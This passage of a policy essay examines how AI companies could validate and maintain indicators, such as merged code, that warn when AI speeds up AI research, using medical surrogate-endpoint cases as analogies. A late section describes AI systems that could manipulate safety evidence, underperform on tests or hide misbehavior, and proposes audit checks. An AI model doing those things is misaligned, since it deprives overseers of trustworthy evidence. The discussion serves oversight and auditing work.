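Even a willing company running four trials a year would need two or three years to collect ten. Companies could reach ten sooner by pooling results, but they are unlikely to share them with each other. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's assessment to avoid helping its rivals.

An outside auditor could collect the results instead. The regression needs only each trial's effect on the indicator, its effect on progress, and how uncertain and how closely related the two estimates are. None of this reveals what a team discovered. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of some automation metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals, and suggest that companies share the more sensitive ones only with auditors or key officials. Their metrics also include trials that compare people with AI, but they warn that these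 take much more effort than surveys or benchmarks.

The auditor would have to agree on definitions with the companies before the first trial. If one company counts test scripts as merged code and another does not, the same model could appear to have different effects at each. The analyst can allow for some of this by fitting a separate intercept for each company. With 12 trials from three companies, that leaves eight degrees of freedom, the same number as ten trials from a single company. Pooling would therefore save time, but 12 pooled trials would give less precision than 12 from one company.

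It is just as important that companies register every trial with the auditor before it begins, so that they cannot quietly drop those in which their favorite indicator failed. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun working with, and that Amodei wants at every frontier developer, could check this. They could watch the draw that decides which teams get a model first and confirm that the waiting teams do not yet have access.

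### Effects on the whole company

A comparison between teams cannot detect a change that affects all of them equally. If a team with the new model discovers a better training method, the company will use it in the next model, and every team will benefit. The discovery may be the most important result of the trial, yet it adds nothing to the difference between the groups. The comparison also leaves out managers' responses to better agents, such as hiring fewer people, ordering more chips or pursuing a different line of research.

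The only evidence for these effects is the record of the company as a whole, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. The 14-day wait applies to all of a company's capabilities research at once, but it is too short to have a detectable effect on that record. Anthropic's capabilities index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, or 1.1 points in 14 days. If the wait slowed progress by a quarter, the index would end up about 0.3 points lower. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimate for Fable 5 on its own similar index has a margin of error of about three points either way.

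## Setting the trigger when validation is incomplete

A company will have to make decisions long before it has run ten trials. Doctors are often in this position. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because malaria can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. The amount of evidence needed to act depends on how much harm would come from acting unnecessarily and how much from failing to act when it was necessary.

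### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that progress has accelerated past the stated level, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting wastes *F* if there was no acceleration, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the same formula with *B* in place of *M* and *H* in place of *F*, so *M* includes only the damage that acting would have prevented. If a pause would have averted half of the harm from an acceleration, *M* is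 that half.

An indicator helps by changing *p*. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its pace has doubled. Its code count gives a positive reading in 80 percent of real doublings (its sensitivity) and a negative one in 70 percent of cases without a doubling (its specificity). Out of 100 such cases, 30 are real doublings, and the count is positive in 24 of them and negative in 6. In the other 70, it is positive in 21 and negative in 49. A positive reading therefore raises the probability of a doubling to 24/45, or 53 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 6/55, or 11 percent.

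| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act above | After a positive reading (53%) | After a negative reading (11%) | Average saving from the indicator, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | Act | Wait | 0.03 |
| 2 | 33% | Act | Wait | 0.27 |
| 5 | 17% | Act | Wait | 0.19 |
| 10 | 9% | Act | Act | 0 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whatever the count is, so it has no use for the count. If a miss is only five times as bad, the decision should depend on the count. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the same pattern among doctors, who need a test only when disease is likely enough to investigate but not likely enough to treat at once.

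The company should work out its action level before it pays for validation. With the other numbers unchanged, the count is useful at ten to one only if its sensitivity is above 84 percent, and at five to one only if it is above 67 percent. Suppose the count caught 8 of 10 past accelerations. The 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 44 to 97 percent. No medical regulator would accept an interval that wide, but a single decision depends on the average over the plausible values, which is 75 percent if the company had no prior view of the sensitivity. At five to one, the company should therefore follow the count now. At ten to one, it should act whatever the count shows, unless more validation shows that the sensitivity is above 84 percent.

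People can agree on the evidence and still disagree about how much harm a false alarm (*F*) or a miss (*M*) would do. A company bears most of the harm from its own false alarms, such as weeks lost to a rival, while much of the harm from a miss falls on everyone else. A company that counted only its own losses might put the ratio of *M* to *F* at one to one and wait for a probability of 50 percent. A government could put it at ten to one and want action at 9 percent. Publishing the ratio along with the trigger would make this disagreement visible.

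The starting probability matters just as much. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, which suggests roughly even odds that it had at least doubled. A negative reading would lower the probability from 50 percent to only 22 percent. Anyone who accepts those odds and a ratio of five to one should favor acting without looking at Anthropic's code count.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same harm twice. When doctors define a disease by the event they want to prevent, such as a new blood clot, they count that event in both the probability and the harm. Someone who defined acceleration as "progress fast enough to cause a catastrophe" would make the same mistake. They propose assuming that the underlying condition is present and estimating the risk of the event instead. Treatment is then worthwhile if the risk of the event without it exceeds the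 harm of treatment divided by the share of the risk that treatment removes. Suppose everyone agrees that progress has doubled, and a precaution does as much harm as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe but removes a fifth of the risk. The precaution is worth taking if the risk without it is above 5 percent.

### Lead time

A correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late to act on. By the conversion in Thomas Kwa's note, algorithmic research runs at double speed when researchers merge about 12.4 times as much code. If the amount of code merged doubles every four months and new safeguards take six months to build, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.83, while the safeguards are being built. To have them ready when research speed doubles, the company therefore has to start building when the amount of code merged reaches 12.4/2.83, or about 4.4 times the old level.

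| Time needed to respond | Trigger if the danger level is 12.4x | Trigger if the danger level is 28x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.4x | 17x |
| 6 months | 4.4x | 10x |
| 8.5 months | 2.8x | 6.4x |
| 12 months | 1.6x | 3.5x |
| 24 months | 0.2x | 0.4x |

The last column uses the rise in code needed to double the pace of overall progress, rather than of algorithmic research alone. The 8.5-month row allows for slow reporting. A quarterly average describes the middle of the quarter, so an average calculated a month after the quarter ends is two and a half months old.

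A trigger below 1x means that the company should have started before its code count rose at all. This is a real problem because, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They also expect defending AI software against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort. No code count could give enough notice for such work, so companies have to begin it without waiting for a trigger and reserve triggers for measures they can put in place within months.

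The four-month doubling time is close to Anthropic's reported growth between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. On these assumptions, the company would have passed 4.4x in the first quarter of 2026. But if its 45-fold figure for the third quarter measures the same thing as the earlier figures, code then began to double about every five weeks. At that rate, six months' notice of 12.4x would again require starting before the rise began. A trigger based on last year's growth gives too little warning if growth speeds up, so the company should recalculate the trigger every quarter.

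Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, applies similar reasoning to the pace of progress itself. It treats AI that could triple the pace of software progress as very dangerous, and recommends that a company pause when the pace has doubled unless strong protections are in place. In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate, algorithms advance three times as fast as normal, so Anthropic's threshold would come at about the point Forethought considers very dangerous, rather than well before it. Acting on a forecast, as Anthropic's policy allows, could restore some of that margin.

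Forethought acknowledges that a warning set at double the pace of progress fails if AI's effect on that pace jumps from small to large in a single step. It therefore adds a test of whether a new model can do a range of AI research tasks on its own. The test only has to be easy enough that any model that could plausibly triple the pace would pass, and it doesn't have to measure the speedup itself.

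### Alarms that medicine acts on

CAST made heartbeat counts the best-known example of a misleading indicator, but the QT interval, measured from the same electrocardiogram, has become a useful alarm. It is the time the ventricles take to contract and recover. Some drugs lengthen it, which can lead to torsades de pointes, a rare and potentially fatal arrhythmia. Six drugs left the US market between 1991 and 2003 because of this problem, according to *An Automated Platform for Assessment of Congenital and Drug-Induced Arrhythmia*. Drug developers have to rely on an indicator because the arrhythmia is too rare for trials to detect an increase in it, as *False Negative ECG Device Results May Increase the Risk of Adverse Events* explains.

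Since 2005, an international guideline has recommended that companies test most new drugs of the relevant kind for this effect. Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, explain that a drug passes the standard test if the upper end of the confidence interval for the average lengthening is below 10 milliseconds. An increase of that size is not dangerous in healthy volunteers, but it might be in a heart patient with more of the drug in the blood. A drug that fails the test usually faces closer heart monitoring in later trials, not a ban. *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* notes that the guideline's main purpose was to show where such monitoring was needed, not to settle whether a drug causes the arrhythmia.

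This test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants reassurance. A company that wanted to show its progress had not doubled would need an interval entirely below 2, but METR's interval for Anthropic's capabilities index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The standard study also includes moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, to check that it could have detected a small effect. Before treating a flat code count as reassuring, an AI company could similarly check whether the count rose when a previous model clearly sped up research. If it did not, a flat count now would be weak evidence against a speedup.

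Ji and colleagues report that no drug has left the US market because of torsades de pointes since the FDA adopted the guideline. This may be partly because chemists have become better at avoiding molecules that block hERG, the potassium channel usually responsible. But according to *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, laboratory screening for hERG has low specificity, so it can label harmless drugs as dangerous. Verapamil, for example, blocks the channel strongly without causing the arrhythmia. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* explains that a drug's effects on other channels can cancel out the danger.

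The number of useful drugs lost this way could be large, since *Transgenic Rabbit Models in Proarrhythmia Research* cites an estimate that 20 to 60 percent of new compounds may affect the heart's ion channels. Nobody can count the losses, because a drug that a company abandons in the laboratory never reaches patients. A cautious AI trigger would also prevent some research, and nobody could count that loss either. Regulators have since reduced the burden of the heart tests. Between 2016 and 2024, a newer method of analysis cut the median number of participants by 35 to 67 percent, depending on the study design.

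Liver tests provide another early warning. Drugs that cause fatal liver failure usually do so in 1 in 10,000 patients or fewer, but a company typically tests a new drug on only 1,000 to 3,000 people. The FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) tells companies to look for a milder combination of signs, known as Hy's law. In these cases, enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells rise to at least three times the normal limit, bilirubin (a waste product the liver normally removes) rises to more than twice its limit, and doctors can find no other cause. Severe liver injury occurs roughly a tenth as often as these cases.

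That ratio makes the indicator valuable. If a drug destroys the liver in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including such a patient, but a 95 percent chance of including at least one Hy's law case. The FDA considers one case worrying and two highly predictive. Trials of dilevalol, a blood-pressure drug, produced two cases in about 1,000 patients, which contributed to the FDA's decision not to approve it. A study in Portugal later revealed fatal liver injury. When trials of tasosartan, another blood-pressure drug, produced a single case, the FDA asked for data from many more patients, and the developer abandoned the drug.

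Raised enzymes alone would have been a poor warning of severe liver injury, since tacrine raises them in as many as half of patients without causing such injury. Adding bilirubin works better because it shows that the damage has begun to impair the liver's function. AI companies could also pair a sensitive indicator with a more specific one. A jump in merged code would prompt a closer look, and the time taken to complete a fixed research task would show whether the extra code came with more useful work.

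Hy's law still predicts individual outcomes poorly. Devarbhavi and Andrade (2025), in *Natural History of Idiosyncratic Drug‐Induced Liver Injury and Prognostic Models*, cite a population study in which it identified 68 percent of the patients who went on to develop acute liver failure and correctly ruled out 92 percent of the others. But only 2 percent of the patients it flagged developed liver failure, because the condition was rare. In registries of more serious cases, more than 10 percent of patients who meet Hy's law die or need a transplant. An AI indicator's record could vary just as much, so a company should not assume that a false-alarm rate from a year of rapid change will hold in a slower one.

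### Approval on an unproven indicator

A company can also use an indicator to justify carrying on, as Anthropic did in August when it concluded from several measures that AI had not yet doubled its pace. This use requires high sensitivity, whereas justifying a burdensome restriction requires high specificity. A code count that misses a fifth of real doublings might be acceptable as one alarm among several but inadequate as the sole reason to proceed.

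Since 1992, the FDA has given some drugs for serious diseases accelerated approval on incomplete evidence. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance, sorts surrogates, which are proxy measures of a drug's benefit, into three grades. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval. One that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, provided the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. A weaker surrogate supports neither kind of approval. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or if the company does not pursue it diligently.

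Companies have often been slow to run these trials. According to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*, NPR found in 2022 that 42 percent of the outstanding studies were delayed by a year or more. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that could take it off the market. Patients also have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo when they can get the drug from their doctor. METR's developers refused to work without AI for much the same reason.

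Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, damaged confidence in the system. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. One of its two large trials had found slower mental decline at the high dose and the other had not, and the agency's outside advisers had opposed approval. The FDA initially gave the manufacturer, Biogen, until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for the drug only within clinical trials. In 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial early, so patients never got the promised answer about whether it worked. A later drug that also clears amyloid, lecanemab, did modestly slow decline, so the indicator may have had some value.

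In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before accelerated approval. The FDA can also set enrollment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and withdrawing an approval has become faster. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), another draft, says that to count as underway, a trial needs a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date believable, and some patients already enrolled. Where recruitment would be especially hard after approval, the FDA may require full enrollment first. Even so, confirming a cancer drug's benefit takes a median of about three years from accelerated approval, during which a frontier AI company might release several generations of models.

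### The dispute over acting early

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their case for urgency is strong, since IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect fully automated AI R&D by 2028. A company that began its first trial now and ran four a year would finish its tenth in mid-2029. By then, it might be too late to use a validated indicator.

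Opponents reply that a false alarm also does harm. IFP recommends preparing for the risks but warns that slowing the frontier could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The argument suits a company that would rather not pause, but it could still be correct. It also applies mainly to long, unilateral pauses, since a response such as keeping better logs does not let competitors get ahead.

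The objection about credibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because checking an indicator repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If errors are independent, a code count with a specificity of 70 percent, checked every quarter for two years, has a 94 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm even if progress never accelerates. With a specificity of 95 percent, the chance is still 34 percent. Requiring two positive readings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the trigger by three months, and it would not help much if the same fault, such as wordy code, inflated both readings.

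The decision rule can include lost credibility in *F*, the harm from a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm creates a 10 percent chance that managers will ignore a later, real one. If a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, this raises *F* by half, and the action level rises from 17 to 23 percent. The company should demand somewhat more evidence, but a positive reading would still be enough to justify acting.

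Indicators can also give conflicting results. IFP observed that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Only a trigger tied to Anthropic's benchmarks would have fired, and each side could have cited its preferred measure as proof that it was right. Clymer and colleagues want preparation to begin immediately, but even they describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action."

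Refusing to prepare also carries a political risk. IFP expects that if serious harm came first, the public would demand action and governments might respond with blunt measures such as a ban on new data centers. People who favor acting early also tend to have different actions in mind from people who favor waiting. There is a very strong case for starting outside reviews and security work early, while the argument for waiting is strongest when the action is a long halt. A company can set a separate trigger level for each action without first settling the general argument.

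### Graded responses

Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger less demanding versions of its precautions. The decision rule places each threshold according to the precaution's cost and the amount of harm it prevents. The ratios below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act above | Evidence that could justify it |
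|---|---|---|---|
| Keep detailed logs, fix the baseline, plan a trial | 50 | 2% | A weak indicator, or none |
| Bring in outside reviewers, restrict internal access to the new model, move some computing power to safety work | 5 | 17% | One fairly good indicator |
| Postpone the next large training run | 0.5 | 67% | Direct evidence of faster progress, or different kinds of evidence that agree |

The company that put the chance of a doubled pace at 30 percent should already be keeping logs and planning a trial, even if the code count is negative. It should also take the middle steps unless the count is negative. A positive count raises the probability to 53 percent, which is not enough to justify postponing the training run.

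The company then tests its new model on a fixed research task. Suppose the test is positive in 60 percent of real doublings and in 10 percent of other cases. A positive result then multiplies the odds by six. If the test's errors are unrelated to those of the code count, the probability rises to 87 percent and the company postpones the run. A negative result would lower the probability to 34 percent, and the middle steps would stay in place. But both measures might exaggerate the effect of a model that is good at coding and little else. If, for this reason, a positive result only doubled the odds, the probability would be 70 percent, just above the threshold for postponing the run.

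A company can lose less from a false alarm by moving the resources it frees to other useful work. IFP's version of pacing would move talent and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. The company would still benefit from that work if the alarm turned out to be false, so it could set a lower action level than it would for a pause that left chips idle.

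Forethought also proposes requiring less evidence of faster progress when there is stronger evidence that AI is causing it. The usual threshold is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, so that a short lucky streak does not trigger a pause. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year's worth in six months would be enough. If the cause is unclear, Forethought recommends at least a temporary pause while the company investigates. That seems reasonable for a short pause, but a company still needs a rule for ending it.

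Every provisional response should therefore come with a test and a date. An AI company could find out within 90 days whether a new model speeds up its research teams. A staggered release to three groups of teams at two-week intervals takes eight weeks, including the initial wait, and Anthropic already asks its outside reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, which brings the total to 86 days. Checking the pace of the whole company takes longer. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, roughly 14 more than before. If it returned to the old rate, after six months it would be about 7 points lower than if the current rate had continued. That gap is more than twice the typical margin of error for one model's score.

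The FDA's experience suggests randomly assigning teams to groups before the release, because once every team has the model, there will be no comparison group. It also shows why the agreement should specify what happens if the company misses the deadline. If a precaution lapsed after 90 days, a company that disliked it could delay the test until then. The precaution should stay in place until the company produces the result, since the company controls how quickly the test gets done.

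The same duty should apply to a company that relies on a low reading to proceed. The FDA advises against accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial would be infeasible. Similarly, if a company refuses to withhold a new model from any research team for even two weeks, outsiders should not accept a low code count as evidence that the model makes little difference.

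## Keeping an indicator valid

LDL cholesterol is among the best-tested indicators in medicine, but it has misled people about a new drug. LDL particles carry cholesterol that builds up in artery walls, and statins lower LDL levels. In *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol*, Baigent, Blackwell and colleagues pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cut major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by 22 percent and deaths from all causes by 10 percent.

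Torcetrapib works differently, by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. This lowers LDL and raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol associated with a lower risk of heart disease. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 patients took the same statin, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72 percent and LDL had fallen by 25 percent in the torcetrapib group. But the drug raised the rate of major cardiovascular events by 25 percent and the death rate by 58 percent, and the investigators stopped the trial early. By then, 1.2 percent of patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 0.8 percent of those on the statin alone, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to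 Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010).

Torcetrapib is another case of the surrogate paradox. It lowered LDL by about 0.58 mmol/L relative to the comparison group. Going by the statin trials, a reduction of that size should have cut cardiovascular events by about 13 percent and deaths by about 6 percent, but both rose.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, think such side effects most likely explain the harm, and note that they also occur in animals that have no CETP for the drug to block. Some of the review's authors work at a company developing a similar drug, so they have an interest in blaming torcetrapib rather than the whole class. Barter and colleagues did not reach a conclusion about the cause.

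A later drug of the same class, anacetrapib, did reduce major coronary events, by 9 percent in a trial of 30,449 people, but the trial's routine blood test overstated how much the drug lowered LDL. The test put the reduction at 0.7 mmol/L, while a more accurate method, used on 2,000 of the patients, put it at only 0.3. Based on the relation found with statins, a reduction of 0.7 would mean about 16 percent fewer events and a reduction of 0.3 about 7 percent. The second prediction is close to the trial's result, so the link between LDL and heart disease seems to have held. The routine test is least accurate when LDL is very low, as it was in patients taking the drug.

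### Approving an indicator for one purpose

The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* reflects this lesson. Each entry lists the disease, the patient group, the surrogate, the type of approval it can support and the drug's mechanism. For example, bone density can support approval of three classes of drug for osteoporosis in men, but only after the treatment has been shown to reduce spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. None of those classes includes fluoride, which made bones denser but easier to break.

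Some entries in the FDA's table are broader. It lists blood pressure as "mechanism agnostic" because many kinds of drug lower it. For LDL in people with high cholesterol, the listed mechanism is "lipid-lowering," which also describes torcetrapib, so the table alone would not have excluded that drug. The FDA says it decides case by case whether a surrogate is acceptable. MDedge quotes a researcher who thinks the table is missing a key column, the evidence behind each surrogate.

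The FDA still approves drugs based on their effect on LDL. In July 2026 it approved enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL by 56 to 59 percent compared with a placebo, while the trial of its effect on patients' health was still running, as HCPLive (2026) reports. Inferring a health benefit from lower LDL is safer for enlicitide than it would have been for torcetrapib, because enlicitide blocks PCSK9, a protein that approved injections already target.

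An AI company could keep a similar register. The entries below are illustrative.

| How researchers use AI | What merged code might indicate | What could break the link |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes lines that a person is writing | How fast people write code | People accept code they would have written anyway |
| Agents write code and run experiments | How many experiments a team can try | Agents run experiments nobody needs, or chips run short |
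| AI chooses research directions | Very little | Better choices may need less code |

A company that validated its code count for the first kind of use would have to validate it from scratch for the second, and it might need a different indicator for the third.

### What has to stay the same

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, state the usual condition for carrying a surrogate from an old study to a new one. In the notation used earlier, with *S* for code, *T* for progress and *Z* for access to the stronger model, it is

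E_old(*T* | *S* = *s*, *Z* = *z*) = E_new(*T* | *S* = *s*, *Z* = *z*).

Teams with the same kind of access and the same amount of code must, on average, make the same progress in both studies. Researchers cannot check this in the new study, because they are using the surrogate to avoid measuring *T*. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) calls such conditions "strong untestable assumptions" but adds that without some such assumption, there is no reason to borrow from the old study.

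Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how far the relation could shift before the conclusion changed. At the invented company with 180 teams, access to the stronger model raised progress by 0.10 units, plus 0.30 for each extra unit of code. If the next model adds 3 units of code and the relation holds, progress rises by 1.0. The earlier forecast of 1.2 was higher because it assumed that the whole effect would triple, not just the part tied to code. For the model to be useless, its teams would have to make a full unit less progress than the old relation predicts for their code. That is a big shift, so the company can be fairly confident that the model helps.

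Hsiao and colleagues designed their method to detect hidden harm, but someone running an alarm has to worry about a shift in the other direction. If a precaution takes effect at 1.2 units of progress, a shift of only 0.2 would hide an acceleration, and a model that chose slightly better experiments could easily cause a shift that large.

A different problem arises when the treatment stays the same but the teams differ. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that people with the same baseline characteristics would respond alike in both groups, and adjust for the different mix. For example, if a model adds 0.6 units of progress for engineering teams and 0.1 for theory teams, it adds an average of 0.45 at a company where 70 percent of teams do engineering and 0.30 at one where 40 percent do.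 The adjustment helps apply a result from one company to another that uses the same model, but it cannot predict the effect of a new model, since no team of either kind has used it.

### Forecasting the next model

A company can test transfer directly, but only after the fact. Before it measures how much a new model speeds up research, it writes down a forecast based on the code count and gives it to an auditor. It also writes down a second forecast that ignores the code count, such as the average effect of past models. If the first forecast is no closer to the measured speedup than the second, the indicator adds nothing.

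The ten invented trials described earlier gave a line for predicting a model's effect on research pace from its effect on code. Their average effect on pace was a factor of 1.19. Suppose the same company then tests four more models:

| Model | Rise in code | Pace forecast from code | Forecast without code | Measured pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.4x | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 3.0x | 1.40 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
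| 13 | 2.7x | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 14 | 1.5x | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.60 |

For the first three models, predictions using the code count have an average squared error, on a log scale, about a seventh as large as predictions that ignore it. Model 14 is the first that chooses its own experiments. Teams that use it merge little extra code but work 1.6 times as fast, which is above the 95 percent prediction interval's upper limit of 1.37. If the old line still held, a miss this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Given this and the known change in how the model helps, the company should conclude that the line no longer applies to models of this kind.

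The test detects large failures much more reliably than small ones. With ten past trials, the interval runs from about 22 percent below the forecast to 28 percent above it, so a model could speed up research 15 percent more than the code count implied without the test detecting it. Several errors in the same direction would be a warning even if each was inside its interval.

*Comparing Biomarkers as Trial Level General Surrogates* (2015) suggests comparing the new setting, before its result is in, with those already tested. For an AI model, a list of differences might include which tasks it does, how closely people supervise it, how many agents each person runs and how much computing power they have. A short list gives little reassurance, because it may leave out the difference that matters.

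### How using an indicator can spoil it

An indicator can also fail because people have started to use it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides this effect, now known as Goodhart's law, into four variants.

The regressional variant comes from luck. Suppose a company tries 20 ways of setting up its agents and adopts the one with the highest task success, 10 points above average. If half of the variation between setups is noise, that setup's real advantage is only about 5 points. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat.

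The correction assumes that very large errors are rare relative to very large real differences. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when they aren't, the highest scores can correspond to worse results. Code counts are likely to have this problem because an agent can accidentally add a generated file of a million lines, and such files may be what puts teams at the top of a ranking. Capping the size of any single contribution would remove most of this problem.

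In the extremal variant, the indicator goes outside the range in which anyone has tested it. It can then mislead because a simple formula was only an approximation, like a line fitted to code increases of up to 3.4 times and then applied to an increase of 45 times. It can also mislead because conditions change past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, software reviewers might read every change until the volume gets too high and then start to skim, after which extra code would bring extra errors. *Embedded Agency* notes that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate. A company should at least publish the highest reading it has validated, so that everyone can see when the indicator has passed it.

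Causal failures come from acting on the indicator itself, or on something that links it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a system that learns to write longer answers because good answers tend to be long, even though they are long only because they are informative. A quota for merged code would similarly lead engineers to merge more code whether or not it helped research. A less obvious failure can occur when a company changes something that affects both the indicator and the goal. If some researchers merge more code and make more progress because they are better at using agents, training everyone to the same standard removes much of the variation that connected the two, so the correlation between code and progress falls even though research has sped up. A weaker correlation is therefore a reason to investigate the indicator, but not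 enough to discard it.

Adversarial failures come from other people pursuing their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. If a company rewarded teams for their agents' success rate, a team could raise the rate by giving its agents easier tasks or relabeling failures. If 50 of 100 tasks succeeded, recording 20 of the failures as "canceled" and leaving them out of the total would raise the rate from 50 to 62.5 percent.

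### Who is moving the number

The right response depends on whether the indicator was distorted by accident, by the company or by the AI. Accidents are probably the most common cause. For example, someone replaces the tool that attributes code to people or agents, a new model writes shorter programs, or a team reorganizes its codebase. No one is trying to mislead in these cases, so running the old measurement alongside the new one for a few months will usually reveal the problem.

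A company may also have reasons to prefer different answers for different audiences. A large increase in output per engineer appeals to investors and job candidates, while a large increase in the pace of AI progress can trigger a safety commitment. Anthropic's August risk report put AI's effect on its progress at less than a factor of two, and its later securities filing reported 45 times as much code per engineer. Both figures could be accurate, since they measure different things over different periods, but a company can choose whichever measure suits each audience. Outsiders could reasonably ask it to publish the same registered indicators in both kinds of document. Five estimates in a row just below a threshold would be suspicious even though a single one proves nothing, so outsiders should also look at a series of results.

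AI itself is the newest source of distortion, because it increasingly writes the code, keeps the records, grades the tasks and helps analyze the results. It could bias an indicator unintentionally, for instance by giving higher marks to work that resembles its own. Anthropic warns in version 3.4 of its policy that AI systems used inside AI companies could also have the opportunity to deliberately manipulate the evidence people use to assess the safety of successor systems. It recommends that once AI can automate research, developers hold their analysis of threats from AI to very high standards of evidence and consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect.

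The manipulation could make progress look either faster or slower. A model that deliberately did badly on tests would make it look slower, which is the more dangerous error for an alarm. Chan and colleagues point out that attempts by AI systems to hide misbehavior could make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. But they also note that AI agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, as long as the agents cannot edit the logs.

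A company can check an AI grader by adding tasks whose outcomes people have already established to the ones it grades. Suppose the company adds 100 known failures each quarter, without labeling them. If the grader passes 15 in one quarter and 30 in the next, the difference is probably not due to chance, and the company should not trust a rise in measured success between those quarters. People must choose these tasks and keep them away from the models, or the check will have the same weakness as the grader.

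### A maintenance routine

The company must first register a definition of the indicator, and an auditor keeps a dated copy. The definition should state exactly what counts, the denominator, the exclusions, the data source, the kind of AI use for which the company validated the indicator, and the range it tested. If the company wants to change the definition, it reports the indicator under both versions for two quarters so that readers can see how much of any change comes from the new definition.

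The company also needs held-out indicators, which are not used to set pay, train models or trigger commitments. These might include the share of merged programs still in use after 90 days and performance on a private set of research tasks. If the amount of merged code keeps rising but the held-out indicators stop rising, people or models may be working to increase that amount for its own sake. An indicator is no longer held out once the company starts to act on it, so the auditor should have replacements ready.

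An outside auditor should recalculate the main indicator from raw data (the code repository, the agents' logs and the computing records) rather than from a summary the company prepared. This need not take long, because the auditor can check a random sample. If the company classified all 300 merged changes in the sample correctly, its true error rate is probably below 1 percent. The auditor, rather than the company, must draw the sample, and must be able to see whether anyone has deleted records.

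Revalidation needs dates as well as reasons. The FDA updates its table every six months. An AI company could use the same maximum interval but revalidate sooner if it releases a new generation of models, gives AI a new kind of work, or sees a reading above the tested range. The invented company might adopt these rules:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
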